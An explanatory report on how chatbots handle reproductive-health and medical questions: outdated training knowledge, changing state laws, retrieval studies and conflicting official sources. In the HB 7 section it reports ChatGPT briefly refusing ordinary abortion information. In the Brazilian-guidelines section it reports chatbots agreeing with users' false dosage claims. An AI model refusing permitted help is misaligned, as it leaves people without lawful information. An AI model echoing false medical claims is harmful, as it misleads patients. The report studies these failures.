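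Several laws often take effect on the same day. In *Restrictive Medication Abortion and HPV Vaccine Laws Take Effect in 3 States*, Moseley-Morris (2026) reports on laws that took effect on 1 July 2026. Hawaii also strengthened its shield laws that day, which protect abortion providers from legal action by other states. If/When/How, which helps run an online guide to AI and abortion information, warns that even a small mistake about laws or options can cause delays and confusion.

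### Why a model keeps the old answer

A model's knowledge is already some months old when the model is released, because developers keep testing and adjusting the model after its training cutoff. The knowledge then gets older for as long as people use the model. Developers now release new models every few months, so people can switch to more recent knowledge sooner, but even a new model's knowledge is out of date.

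A model can also give an old answer even when its training data included the new one. Training adjusts a model to predict what usually comes next in the text it reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 950 pages say Mirena lasts five years and 50 newer ones say eight. If nothing in the question indicated a date, a model that had learned these proportions perfectly would be 19 times as likely to answer "five" as "eight". Later training or mentioning the current year may correct this.

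*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Meta AI and Perplexity on 60 legal cases, and some of its results fit this explanation. On two sets of ten cases about long-settled contract rules, the chatbots got between 80% and 100% right. On ten cases about a 2018 change to India's law on enforcing contracts and related court decisions, ChatGPT got 70% right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%.

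The 2018 change was years old by then, so the training cutoff is unlikely to explain most of these errors. The researchers suspect that the larger body of older rulings outweighed the newer law, but they acknowledge that the chatbots' answers alone can't establish the cause. There were also only ten cases, and they may have been harder. Perplexity searches the web, so some of its mistakes may have come from the pages it found.

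A model has no reliable way to detect that its knowledge is out of date. It doesn't store a date with each fact. If the software provides today's date, the model can work out how much time has passed since its training, but not what happened in that time. Its confidence is also a poor guide, because it can be highly confident in an outdated fact that almost all its training data supported, such as the constitutional right to abortion, which *Dobbs* ended.

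Having developers decide by subject which questions need a search is therefore safer than letting the model search only when it seems unsure. But the software still has to detect that a question involves the law. *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) found that chatbots from all the leading providers answered with direct links to prediction markets, where people can bet on elections. Such bets are a misdemeanour in Texas and banned in 31 other states, though the markets argue that federal law governs what they do. A user can ask how to place a bet without asking whether it is legal, just as a 15-year-old can ask where to get an IUD without asking about consent.

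Premise 2 has one small exception. Legislatures pass many laws months before they take effect, so a model can learn about a change before it happens. The model then needs today's date to work out which rule applies.

### "Can you get an IUD without parent permission?"

The models that Levy and colleagues tested answered this question by saying that minors in the United States don't need permission. Felix and colleagues counted the state rules in August 2025, and their figures show how often that is true:

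- In 24 states and the District of Columbia, every minor can consent to contraception.
- In 12 states, the law explicitly lets some minors consent, such as those above a certain age or with a referral, and doesn't say what the others can do.
- In nine states, no law explicitly allows or forbids it.
- In five states, minors need a parent's consent for anything they can't buy over the counter.

So the generic answer was clearly right in only about half the states.

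California, Texas and Illinois show how much the rules differ. The table uses a state-by-state list that the National Youth Rights Association, a campaign group, updated in September 2026. The Illinois rows also use the text of the new law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0570*.

| State | Can a minor get an IUD without a parent's permission? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, at any age | The rule covers all reversible contraception but not sterilisation. |
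| Texas | Usually not | One exception is for minors aged 16 or over who live apart from their parents and manage their own money. |
| Illinois, until 31 December 2026 | Sometimes | She must be married, pregnant or a parent, face a serious health hazard without it, or have a referral from a doctor, a member of the clergy or Planned Parenthood. |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, at any age | The new law expressly includes long-acting reversible methods, such as IUDs. |

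A court ruling made the Texas answer out of date, although the wording of the federal rule behind it did not change. For decades, Texas teenagers could get birth control without a parent's consent from clinics funded by Title X, the federal family planning programme. The Texas Tribune's *How Texas teens lost the one program that allowed birth control* (2024) explains that a father sued, arguing that state law gave him the right to decide whether his daughters received contraception. In March 2024 a federal appeals court agreed that the programme violated his rights under Texas law.

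The court left in place the federal rule that forbids Title X clinics to require a parent's consent. But the Office of Population Affairs' *OPA Program Policy Notice* (2024) announced that the government would not enforce the rule in Texas. A chatbot could therefore quote the rule accurately and still send a girl in Dallas to a clinic that would need a parent's consent. The National Youth Rights Association's entry for Texas still mentions Title X as an exception.

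In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that, from the following January, lets minors get birth control without permission. Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs new laws on birth control, AI regulations, play-based learning* (2026) reported that the law "allows" this and that half of states "now" do so. A chatbot that repeated this to a 15-year-old in Chicago in early December would be wrong, because the law would not yet be in effect. A good answer would tell her that she can ask Planned Parenthood or a doctor for a referral now, or consent for herself from the new year.

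### Tests on state abortion law

Naming the state doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Encarnación and Metaxa tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, a pilot study for a workshop at the CHI 2025 conference on human-computer interaction. Every question named one of three states: Alabama, which has a total ban; Pennsylvania, which allows abortion until 24 weeks but with many restrictions; or New Jersey, which sets no limit on how late in pregnancy it can take place.

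The researchers based six questions on Reddit posts and put each one to both chatbots three times per state, which gave 108 long answers. They checked the answers against the state laws and found that 34% contained something false or misleading and 45% left out relevant details. Only 19% of the sets of three answers to the same question were consistent. This test was strict, because a set counted as inconsistent if the chatbot cited different sources, even when the answers meant much the same.

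| State | Incomplete answers, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 25 |
| Alabama | 22 |
| New Jersey | 2 |

Answers about New Jersey were rarely incomplete, because the state has no list of restrictions to leave out. But they contained more errors than answers about either of the other states. In one answer, ChatGPT described a mandatory 24-hour waiting period that New Jersey doesn't have. It may have been repeating what it had learned about states that do have waiting periods, though the pilot can't show this. The most specific questions produced the most errors.

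Some questions also left out the reason for a procedure. They asked whether someone has to wait for a D&C, which doctors use for abortions and for other purposes, such as treating a miscarriage. In a state with a waiting period for abortions, the answer may depend on why she needs one.

Google and OpenAI have since replaced both models. Gemini cited web pages in some of its answers, so not all the errors are evidence of what the models learned in training. Three states are also too few to show which kinds of law cause the most errors, especially since the answers in ContextSRH were usually correct for permissive states such as Vermont. Encarnación and Metaxa designed the pilot as a first step towards testing all 50 states.

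### Texas's law on mailed abortion pills

Texas had already banned abortion pills when its governor signed House Bill 7 in September 2025. According to The Texas Tribune's *New Texas law restricting abortion pills beefs up an existing legal tool* (2025), the law gave private citizens a way to enforce the existing ban and a financial reason to do so, without adding a new ban. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Protecting Doctors from Texas’s Bounty Hunter Law* explains that they can seek at least $100,000 in court from anyone who makes, distributes, mails or provides the pills in Texas. Texas Freedom Network's *TFN Explains* adds that people and companies outside Texas can be sued, but delivery drivers and the pregnant woman can't.

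HB 7 therefore did little to change the legal position of a woman who asked a chatbot how to get an abortion in Texas. But it did change the risk to anyone who mailed her pills, and so perhaps her chances of getting them.

The law took effect on 4 December 2025. Mashable's *Abortion resources, and sometimes misinformation, proliferate on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that ChatGPT briefly responded to the question "How can I get an abortion in Texas?" that month by saying it couldn't help "plan or facilitate an abortion". A few days later, it was offering practical information and resources again. Advocates tracking its answers hadn't seen such a curt reply a month earlier. In another exchange, a user asked ChatGPT to check whether anyone had reported receiving pills in the past 30 days, and it wrongly said nobody had.

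Mashable suggests that ChatGPT may have given news about HB 7 more weight than the shield laws in other states, that OpenAI's safety rules may have been too crude for the new law, or that the refusal was a fluke. OpenAI did not comment before publication. The timing fits the first explanation but isn't strong evidence for it, because ChatGPT's answers also vary from day to day and from user to user. The refusal was a poor answer under both the old law and the new one, because someone asking about her options can't be sued under HB 7.

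The situation kept changing after December. On 1 February 2026 a California doctor became the first person to face a claim under HB 7, when the plaintiff added the claim to an existing lawsuit. The Texas Tribune reported that the plaintiff would seek at least $100,000 for each violation since the law took effect. An appeals court later ruled on whether patients could get mifepristone, a drug used in medication abortion, by mail.

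The Dallas Observer's *FAQs About Abortion in Texas* added that ruling in a 2026 update, but its opening paragraph still says that the Texas law took effect "last week". A chatbot that counted back from the date of the update would be wrong by months about when the law took effect.

### Local law for an anonymous user

Even an up-to-date source can't show a chatbot which state's law applies to the user, so Levy and colleagues' two recommendations conflict here. Without asking, the chatbot can only list every state's rule or link to a page that does. Alternatively, it could make an exception and ask only for the user's state.

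| | Accuracy | Effort for the user | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every state | Good if all the entries are current and she reads the right one | She has to find one entry among 50 | The chatbot company gets only her question |
| Link to a list | As good as the page, including any later updates | She has to open the page and may have to interpret legal footnotes | The website sees a visit from her IP address, and her browser may record it |
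| Ask for the state | Potentially the best, because the chatbot can check one rule and its start date | One or two words | The chatbot company gets her question and a state |

A list of 50 rules goes out of date much faster than any single rule. In 2026, Idaho, Illinois, Louisiana and Virginia passed laws affecting minors' consent or access to contraception. The April 2026 version of the Guttmacher Institute's *Minors' Access to Contraceptive Services* was published before Illinois passed its law and Louisiana's changes took effect. The institute published an update on 1 August. Anyone who follows a link to the page will see the update, but a chatbot's answers won't reflect it if they rely on training data that has only the April version.

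Some answers in a list may also be uncertain. Guttmacher describes the position in Arizona as unresolved, because the state attorney general said in 1977 that minors could get contraception without a parent's consent, but the legislature passed a broad law on parents' rights in 2010. A chatbot that answered yes or no would be giving an answer that this entry doesn't support.

Following a link reveals less to the chatbot company than naming a state does, but the linked website can often tell how visitors arrived. Women on Web, which provides abortion pills online, told Mashable that visitors from ChatGPT complete its consultations more often than those from Google search, Facebook or Reddit. A girl who shares a computer with her parents may also worry more about the browser history than about the chatbot company.

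If the chatbot does ask for a location, it should ask "In which state would you get the IUD?" rather than "Where do you live?" A clinic generally follows the law of the state it is in, so a girl from Texas who can get to a clinic in New Mexico needs to know New Mexico's rule. KFF's *Minors’ Authority to Consent to Contraceptive Services* lists New Mexico among the states where minors can consent. Asking about the clinic's state may also reveal less about her.

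Once the chatbot knows the state, it rarely needs to ask anything else, because it can cover every group there in a few lines, which is the aim of the first recommendation. For example, the age limit is 12 in Delaware and 16 in Rhode Island, and a reply about either state can give the limit without asking the user's age.

Besides reducing privacy, naming a location can make a chatbot's answer less useful. Nedjma Benzekri, who runs the health technology company Women First Digital, told Mashable that someone in Nigeria, where abortion law is restrictive, may get an answer only about the law, while someone in a less restrictive country learns more about how to get care. But the abortion information service I Need an A found that more local questions brought up more practical sources, such as state abortion funds. Neither claim comes from a controlled test, but a chatbot that asks for a user's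 state should use it to add information, not to withhold it.

A reply to the IUD question could combine all this:

> It depends on the state where you'd get it. In about half of US states, anyone under 18 can get an IUD without a parent's permission. In a few, including Texas, you usually need permission. In the others, it may depend on your age or whether a doctor refers you, or the law may be unclear. If you tell me which state the clinic is in, I can look up the current rule. You don't need to say where you live or how old you are. If you'd rather not name a state, I can list the rules for every state.

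Naming a state is probably worth it for most people with this question. For questions about abortion, the chatbot should give the list first, then warn of the risk before inviting the user to name a state.

### What a search reveals

When a chatbot looks up the law, it may also pass the user's question to another company's search service. In 2025, OpenAI said on its help pages that ChatGPT could share search queries with outside services, including Microsoft's Bing, without linking them to the user's identity. ChatGPT could also share a general location estimated from the user's IP address, and could use saved memories when writing the query.

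Removing the user's identity helps, but the query itself can still reveal personal details. Suppose a girl writes, "I'm 15 and I live in Amarillo. Can I get an IUD without my mum finding out?" Searching for "IUD age 15 Amarillo without parents" would give the search company almost everything she had said. "Texas minor consent IUD" would give it the subject and the state. "Minors' contraception consent laws by state" wouldn't reveal her location, and the model could find the Texas entry in the results.

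The broadest query is therefore the most private, and for this question it would probably work as well as the others. The chatbot company would still know what the girl wrote, but the search company would have no record of her age or town for the police or anyone else to request.

The company could avoid sending a query by keeping its own copy of the list and updating it every day. The daily request to Guttmacher's website would be the same however many people had asked about IUDs, so it would reveal nothing about any of them. This would suit common questions whose answers fit in a maintained list. It would have worked less well in the week HB 7 took effect, when a woman in Texas needed to know whether providers were still sending pills. The chatbot would have had to search the latest news, probably with a query that named Texas.

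## Whether looking facts up gives better answers

A search that names Texas reveals something about the user, so it is worth doing only if it improves her answer. The retrieval argument assumes it will, based on two premises that are not true in general: outside sources are current and correct (premise 3), and models use them well (premise 4). A search can easily return a page that is old, one-sided or wrong. The strongest models usually make good use of a good document, but small models often do worse with documents than without them.

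### How retrieval works and where it fails

Suppose a woman asks, "My Mirena is nearly six years old. Do I need a new one?" The FDA now allows eight years, but many older web pages still list five. A chatbot that looks facts up goes through five steps, and each can go wrong.

1. **Query.** The software turns her message into search words, such as "Mirena how long does it last". If it searches for "IUD" instead, it may find pages about copper IUDs, which last longer.
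2. **Search.** A program looks for matching pages on the web or in a fixed collection. If the collection dates from 2021, it can't contain the right answer.
3. **Ranking.** The program sorts the matches and keeps the top few. An old page may come first.
4. **Adding passages to the input.** The software copies the chosen text into the model's input. Many systems cut documents into pieces of a fixed length, and a piece may lose the sentence that gives its date or an exception.
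5. **Answer.** The model writes a reply from the passages and its internal knowledge. It may misread the passages, ignore them or blend old advice with new.

Old information gets into answers most easily at the ranking step. A common method called BM25 scores a page by how many of the query's words it contains, with more weight for rare words. Other methods turn the query and the page into vectors and compare their meaning. Some systems combine two such rankings by giving each page 1/(60 + *r*) points for its position *r* in each. A page that comes first in one ranking and tenth in the other gets 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307 points. A page that comes third in both gets 2/63 = 0.0317, so it ranks higher.

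None of these scores depends on when someone wrote the page or whether it is true. A page from 2015 that says Mirena lasts five years matches the woman's question just as well as a recent one that says eight. Commercial search engines also rank pages by age and reputation, but the companies that run them don't publish exactly how.

### Small gains and some losses on settled questions

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the broadest tests of retrieval in medicine. Five open models, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, answered ten sets of medical questions drawn from patients, exams and research. The researchers compared four search methods and four collections: 16 million PubMed research abstracts, medical textbooks, doctors' online replies from HealthCareMagic, and posts from Yahoo Answers, where anyone could reply. The models usually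 received the five best matches.

Gains from retrieval were usually no more than one or two points. On the multiple-choice questions, four of the five models did worse with retrieval, whichever collection they used.

| Model | Correct without retrieval | With the best collection | With the worst collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7% | 72.3% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
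| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 80.9% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4% | 86.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6% | 84.9% | 84.0% |

On questions that needed a written answer, the researchers measured how closely each reply's wording matched a reference answer. This measure is crude because a correct reply in different words scores badly. Retrieval raised the average score by at most 1.2 points out of 100. The clear exception was a set of research questions based on PubMed papers, where searching PubMed raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 21.7 to 27.4. Retrieval helped most when the collection being searched was likely to contain the answer.

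The quality of the collection made surprisingly little difference. On one set of exam questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 91.7% with Yahoo Answers and 81.1% with medical textbooks. The model could probably have answered most of the questions without the documents, in which case the scores mainly reflect how much each collection interfered with its answers, not which one is the better medical source.

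Two years earlier, Xiong and colleagues had reported much better results from a test called MIRAGE, in which retrieval improved accuracy by up to 18%. That was the best result among 41 combinations of models, search methods and document collections, so it isn't comparable with a typical gain. The study also tested older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which had more room to improve with retrieval. Two of MIRAGE's five question sets came from biomedical research, where Nourbakhsh and colleagues also saw their largest gains.

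A simple calculation shows why the same search can help one model a lot and another hardly at all. Let *p* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly without searching. Let *f* be the chance that a search fixes a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it spoils a right one. The overall gain is then

(1 − *p*)*f* − *pb*

The table uses **invented values** of *f* = 40% and *b* = 5%.

| Questions | Correct without search | Gain from search |
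|---|---|---|
| Settled facts, strong model | 85% | about 2 points |
| Settled facts, weaker model | 60% | 13 points |
| Facts that changed after training | 20% | 31 points |

In practice, *f* and *b* also differ between models. Mistral-7B had the most to gain from searching but lost the most, presumably because documents often misled it.

The last row matters most for the retrieval argument. Nourbakhsh and colleagues mostly used questions with stable answers, so their study barely tests whether retrieval helps with facts that have changed. For those facts, even an unreliable search may give better answers than a model's internal knowledge. The five models they tested are also much weaker than today's best, and the researchers acknowledge that stronger models may use documents better.

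A smaller test in the study measured how well models use the documents a search finds. The researchers chose 100 research questions with yes, no or maybe answers, for which another model had judged that every search method found enough information. With those documents, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 41% to as much as 66%, while Qwen2.5-72B's didn't improve. When the researchers added 20 unrelated documents to those found by BM25, a keyword search method, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 66% to 26%, which is worse than picking one of the three answers at random.

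A chatbot that searches the whole web for "IUD parental consent" will also find irrelevant material, such as news about other states, clinic advertisements and arguments about proposed laws. If irrelevant material makes a model's answers worse, it may answer better with two well-chosen pages than with twenty.

### Guidelines that have changed

Two tests from 2026 used medical advice that really had changed. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of clinical guidelines and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". The researchers let two OpenAI models search for information using ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools, or Biomni, a research agent for biology and medicine.

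| Model | No tools | With ToolUniverse | With Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5 | 79.7% | 85.3% | 76.6% |

The same model gained 5.6 points with one tool and lost 3.2 with the other, so the results depend heavily on how developers set up the search. The exact gain is uncertain because the paper also reports a score of 70.7% for GPT-5 without tools, from a run that included reordered versions of the questions. Compared with that score, both tools would appear to help.

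Guan and colleagues blame one wrong answer on a conflict between sources. The model had found the correct guideline in a medical database, but a web search then added other documents, and the model chose the wrong option. In that case, searching less would probably have given a better answer.

This test also provides little evidence about facts that are entirely new to a model, because its current guidelines date from 2008 to 2026 and GPT-5 could have learned many of them during training. Accuracy without tools fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest it fell because older advice outnumbers newer advice in the training text. If so, a chatbot may need to look up even a guideline that came out a year or two before its cutoff.

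The other test gave models the right document instead of having them search for it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes to guideline recommendations. They showed 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and asked for up-to-date advice. Another model graded the replies on whether they reflected the change, were clinically correct, and included every important part of the change.

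| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's results are the best evidence for premise 4. A model that gives correct advice in more than nine cases out of ten after reading the new guideline will usually do better than one that has never seen it. But about one in five of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were incomplete. For instance, a new guideline might extend a treatment to another group of patients only after a blood test, and a reply could mention the group but leave out the test.

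Some omissions are harmless, but many aren't. Two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's replies, found that 144 didn't include the whole change, and judged 61 of those clinically incorrect. The sample deliberately overrepresented some kinds of change, so these proportions may not hold for all 1,709.

Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence ahead of the old recommendation. With this instruction, clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Fewer replies kept outdated advice, but the share of replies that included the whole change hardly moved, at 59.3%.

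Qwen3-4B kept outdated advice in 10.6% of cases where a guideline had widened the group it applied to, compared with 3.0% of cases where the guideline had simply added a recommendation. Illinois's new contraception law also widens the group it applies to, by extending an existing right to all minors. Nobody has shown that models make the same mistake with laws, but developers should test for it.

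### Searches that favour a country or a claim

A chatbot that looks things up may still assume that the user is American. *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* reports how well three models followed brain-imaging guidelines, half from the United States and half from elsewhere. Web search improved results on the non-US guidelines for GPT-o3 and Mistral but not for DeepSeek. With search, all three still did better on the US guidelines, by 90% to 80% for GPT-o3, 83% to 63% for Mistral and 80% to 50% for DeepSeek. With only 30 questions of each kind, the difference was statistically clear only for DeepSeek.

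A search can also seem to confirm a mistake in the user's question. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) tested Google's AI Overview, the summary above many search results, on statements about Brazilian clinical guidelines. AI Overview tended to agree with the statements, including false ones about doses and about who shouldn't take a medicine. Retrieval isn't the only possible cause, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which isn't a search product, also tended to agree, doing so with 63% of the statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with 49%, which the researchers considered well balanced.

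A woman who takes norethindrone might ask, "I can be up to 12 hours late with my mini-pill, right?" Her limit is three hours, but some other progestogen-only pills allow 12, so a search using her words will find reputable pages that seem to support her. A search for "norethindrone missed pill" is more likely to find the right rule. It also leaves out the 12-hour figure, so it returns fewer pages that happen to agree with her.

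### Documents that contradict each other

Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, studied what happens when the retrieved documents disagree. They took official Australian leaflets on 1,476 medicines and asked the same six questions about each medicine, such as what it is for and whether it has side effects. For each question they collected up to 20 research abstracts from PubMed, published between 1975 and 2025. A program searched for pairs of sentences on the same subject and estimated how likely the two sentences were to contradict each other.

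Five open models then answered each question from five abstracts, which the researchers chose in three ways. The scores below measure how much the wording of an answer overlaps with the leaflet's, from 0 to 1, and are averaged across the models.

| Abstracts given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| The closest matches to the question | 0.131 |
| Those that contradicted the others least | 0.118 |
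| Those that contradicted the others most | 0.114 |

Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory abstracts lowered this score by 18.2%, but the results they list for each model give an overall drop of roughly 12.5%. The score fell most for Mixtral, the largest model, by about 20%.

Contradictions may explain only a small part of the drop. Scores fell by about 9% even when the models got the abstracts that contradicted the others least. The researchers hadn't chosen either these abstracts or the contradictory ones for their relevance to the question. Less relevant documents could therefore account for most of the loss, and contradictions for the remaining gap between 0.118 and 0.114.

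The scores also don't measure whether the answers were correct. A leaflet might say "tell your doctor if you are pregnant" while a research abstract reports rates of birth defects, and a good summary of the abstract would share few words with the leaflet. So the study is weak evidence about how much harm contradictions do. It is better evidence that contradictions are common, since about half or more of the abstracts from 2010 onwards had high contradiction scores.

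Documents can disagree for several reasons, and a chatbot should respond differently to each. If the only reason is that one page is older, the chatbot should usually follow the newer one. If two guidelines cover different countries or age groups, both may be right, and the chatbot should say whom each applies to. If experts disagree about the same patients, the chatbot should say so instead of silently choosing a side.

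*From Retrieval to Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model lists what the retrieved documents don't cover, then writes background text to fill the gaps. On medical exam and research questions, small models got 12.5% more answers right with this method than with a standard retrieval system. But it would be risky for facts that change. If a search found the text of a new consent law but not the date it takes effect, the model might supply a date from memory, and the user couldn't tell which part of the answer came from the law.

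### Choosing which sources to trust

Chatbots take medical information from a mixture of good and bad sources. CIDRAP News' *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a test of five chatbots from early 2025. The researchers noted that chatbots draw partly on forums and social media, and can use only the 30% to 50% of scientific papers that are free to read. The questions were designed to provoke errors and the models are now old, but most medical journals still aren't free to read.

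One solution is to grade sources in advance. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba does this for its health assistant. Alibaba grades each document from A to E based on the type of document, who published it and, for journals, how often other researchers cite them. It uses the grades to filter the model's training data and the documents the model can retrieve. Over 40% of the clinical guidelines in its library count as high-authority, compared with 26% of research papers and 5% of books.

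Grading sources works well for choosing between a national guideline and a forum post. It helps less when the disagreement is about values, or when the content of a highly graded source changes.

### Disputes over abortion sources

Campaign for Accountability, a US watchdog group, tested chatbots and found that they directed users to a hotline for "abortion pill reversal". The group's complaint is partly medical and partly about which services a chatbot should recommend.

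A medication abortion normally involves mifepristone, then a second drug, misoprostol, a day or two later. Supporters of abortion reversal say a woman who changes her mind after the first drug can take progesterone instead of the second and stay pregnant. In a large set of cases published in 2018, about half of the women who tried this stayed pregnant. But some pregnancies continue after mifepristone alone, and the study didn't randomly assign women to take progesterone or go without it, so it can't establish whether progesterone helped.

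Researchers in California tried to make that comparison in a trial. They planned to include 40 women but stopped after 12, because three bled so heavily that they went to hospital by ambulance. Two of the three had taken a placebo and one progesterone. The trial was too small to show whether progesterone works, but it suggests that stopping after the first drug can be dangerous. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists says science doesn't support reversal.

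A chatbot can therefore answer the medical question without taking a position on abortion. It should say that nobody has shown the treatment to work, that stopping halfway may cause severe bleeding, and that a woman who has changed her mind should contact a doctor quickly. This advice is useful whether or not a woman wants to continue her pregnancy.

The wording of the question may partly explain the referrals. Most doctors don't use the phrase "abortion pill reversal", so a search for it probably favours pages from organisations that promote the treatment. A second search for "stopping after mifepristone" would find more of the medical evidence.

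Students for Life, an American anti-abortion group, complains, by contrast, that chatbots help people obtain abortions where abortion is illegal. This complaint also raises a factual question, because the law may forbid one person's action and allow another's. Idaho's ban exempts the patient, and an adult who travels to Oregon can legally have an abortion there, so a chatbot that lists an Oregon clinic for her isn't directing her to an illegal service. Pills posted to Texas are a harder case, because Texas lets people sue the sender while other states have laws that protect senders. An accurate answer would explain both kinds of law.

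Even when a chatbot has the facts right, people will disagree about which services it should list, and searching can't settle that. Someone who believes abortion is wrong may object to any list of clinics, and someone who supports abortion rights may object to any mention of a pregnancy centre that opposes abortion. But the chatbot can describe each service accurately, including what it doesn't offer, and match the list to what the user asked for. A woman who asks where she can get an abortion should get places that provide abortions or help people reach them. A list of abortion clinics wouldn't help her if she had asked for support in continuing a pregnancy.

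### When an official page changes

Many systems treat government health agencies as the safest sources. In November 2025 one of the best known, the CDC, reversed its position on whether vaccines cause autism, a question that scientists considered settled. Its page on the subject had said that studies showed no link. The new version said that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

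The US health department told CBS News that existing studies hadn't "definitively ruled out potential associations" and that health agencies had ignored some research on possible biological causes. But no study can rule out every possible link, however weak, so by that standard an agency could never say that anything doesn't cause autism. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) calls the new claim false and notes that the scientific consensus has held for decades.

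In July 2026, eight months later, the agency revised the page but still described "vaccines do not cause autism" as a claim without evidence, according to Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*. In August, President Trump ordered changes to childhood vaccination and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that the health secretary's own research had yet to find evidence of a link.

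The CDC's website also contradicted itself for a while. Patient Care Online (2025) found that a separate page about children's vaccines still said that studies "continue to show no relationship between vaccines and autism". A chatbot could have cited the CDC for either answer, depending on which page its search ranked first.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how chatbots handled the change. The table shows how different designs would probably respond to the question "Do vaccines cause autism?"

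| What the chatbot uses | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Internal knowledge only | No. Most of what it learned supports this, but it may not be able to explain why the CDC's page disagrees. |
| The newest official US page | Studies haven't ruled it out. The answer is current, official and misleading. |
| Whichever CDC page ranks first | It could have been either in late 2025. |
| The CDC's page, reviews of the research and several independent medical bodies | No, with an explanation of what the CDC changed and why others disagree. |

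In this case old internal knowledge would do better than a search for the latest official page. The reverse is true of abortion law, because a legislature decides what the law is and its published text settles the matter. The CDC can't decide whether vaccines cause autism. Its page shows what the agency says about the research, and is only as good as that research.

If a father asks which vaccines the CDC recommends for a baby, the chatbot has to look up the CDC's current schedule, because the agency decides what is on it. But the schedule is only one of several sources for answering which vaccines his baby needs.

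Doctors have already had to make this adjustment. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians feel they can no longer send families to the CDC for reliable information, and that some have written their own guidance. ASAN (2025), a group run by autistic people, advises its community to use several other sources, including the American Academy of Pediatrics and the Vaccine Education Center at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

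Replacing the CDC with another single authority would leave the same weakness, since any organisation can change its advice for bad reasons. Discarding everything the CDC publishes would also be excessive. Its contraception chart, for example, is older than the new autism page, and specialists can check it against the research and other countries' guidance. A developer should grade individual documents instead of whole websites, and review a grade when the document changes.

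When an official medical page reverses its position, the chatbot could check whether the page cites new evidence that could justify the change, and whether independent medical bodies, including some in other countries, have changed their advice too, before passing on the new advice. The autism page would easily fail the second check. A sound revision might also fail it at first, because one agency often acts before the others. The chatbot should therefore report the disagreement and not simply stay with the old advice.

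An answer to the vaccine question could say:

> No. Decades of research have found no link between vaccines and autism. You may see something different on the CDC's website, because the agency changed its page in November 2025 to say that studies hadn't ruled out a link. Major medical groups, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, reject that claim. I can show you the main studies if you'd like.

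Leaving out the CDC would make the answer shorter, but a parent who had read the new page might then assume the chatbot was out of date.

### A rule for looking facts up

A developer who follows Levy and colleagues' advice to use outside sources has to decide which facts to look up, which sources to use and what to do when the sources disagree. These decisions depend on the kind of question the user asks.

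| Question | Best source | Date to show | If sources conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does an IUD sit? | Internal knowledge is enough | None | Conflict is unlikely |
| How long does a Mirena last? | The current official product label | When the label last changed | Follow the current label for her country |
| Can I take the pill if I get migraines? | A current clinical guideline | The guideline's year | Say who disagrees, and suggest the safer option until she has spoken to a clinician |
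| Can a minor get an IUD in Illinois without a parent? | The law itself, or a legal summary that someone keeps up to date | When the rule takes effect, and when someone last checked it | Say that the position is unclear and give a legal helpline |
| Does this clinic fit IUDs? | The clinic | When the clinic last updated the information | Tell her to phone before travelling |
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Reviews of the research and several independent medical bodies | When any official advice changed | Say which answer the evidence supports, and mention any official body that disagrees |

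The date at the top of a web page isn't always the right one to show. An editor may have updated one paragraph and left the rest, as the Dallas Observer did with its guide to abortion in Texas. A new law may also not be in force yet. For legal questions, it is therefore most useful to give both the date the rule starts and the date it was checked, as in "This rule starts on 1 January 2027, and I checked it today." If the chatbot only knows when someone else last checked the rule, it should give that date instead of today's.

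A chatbot should also say when its search fails. If it can't find a current rule for Illinois, it could write, "I couldn't find the current law. When I was trained, minors usually needed a referral, but that may have changed." This is better than refusing to answer, because the user learns what to ask a clinic. It is also better than giving the old rule without a warning, especially since a user who sees a search symbol may think the chatbot has just confirmed the rule.

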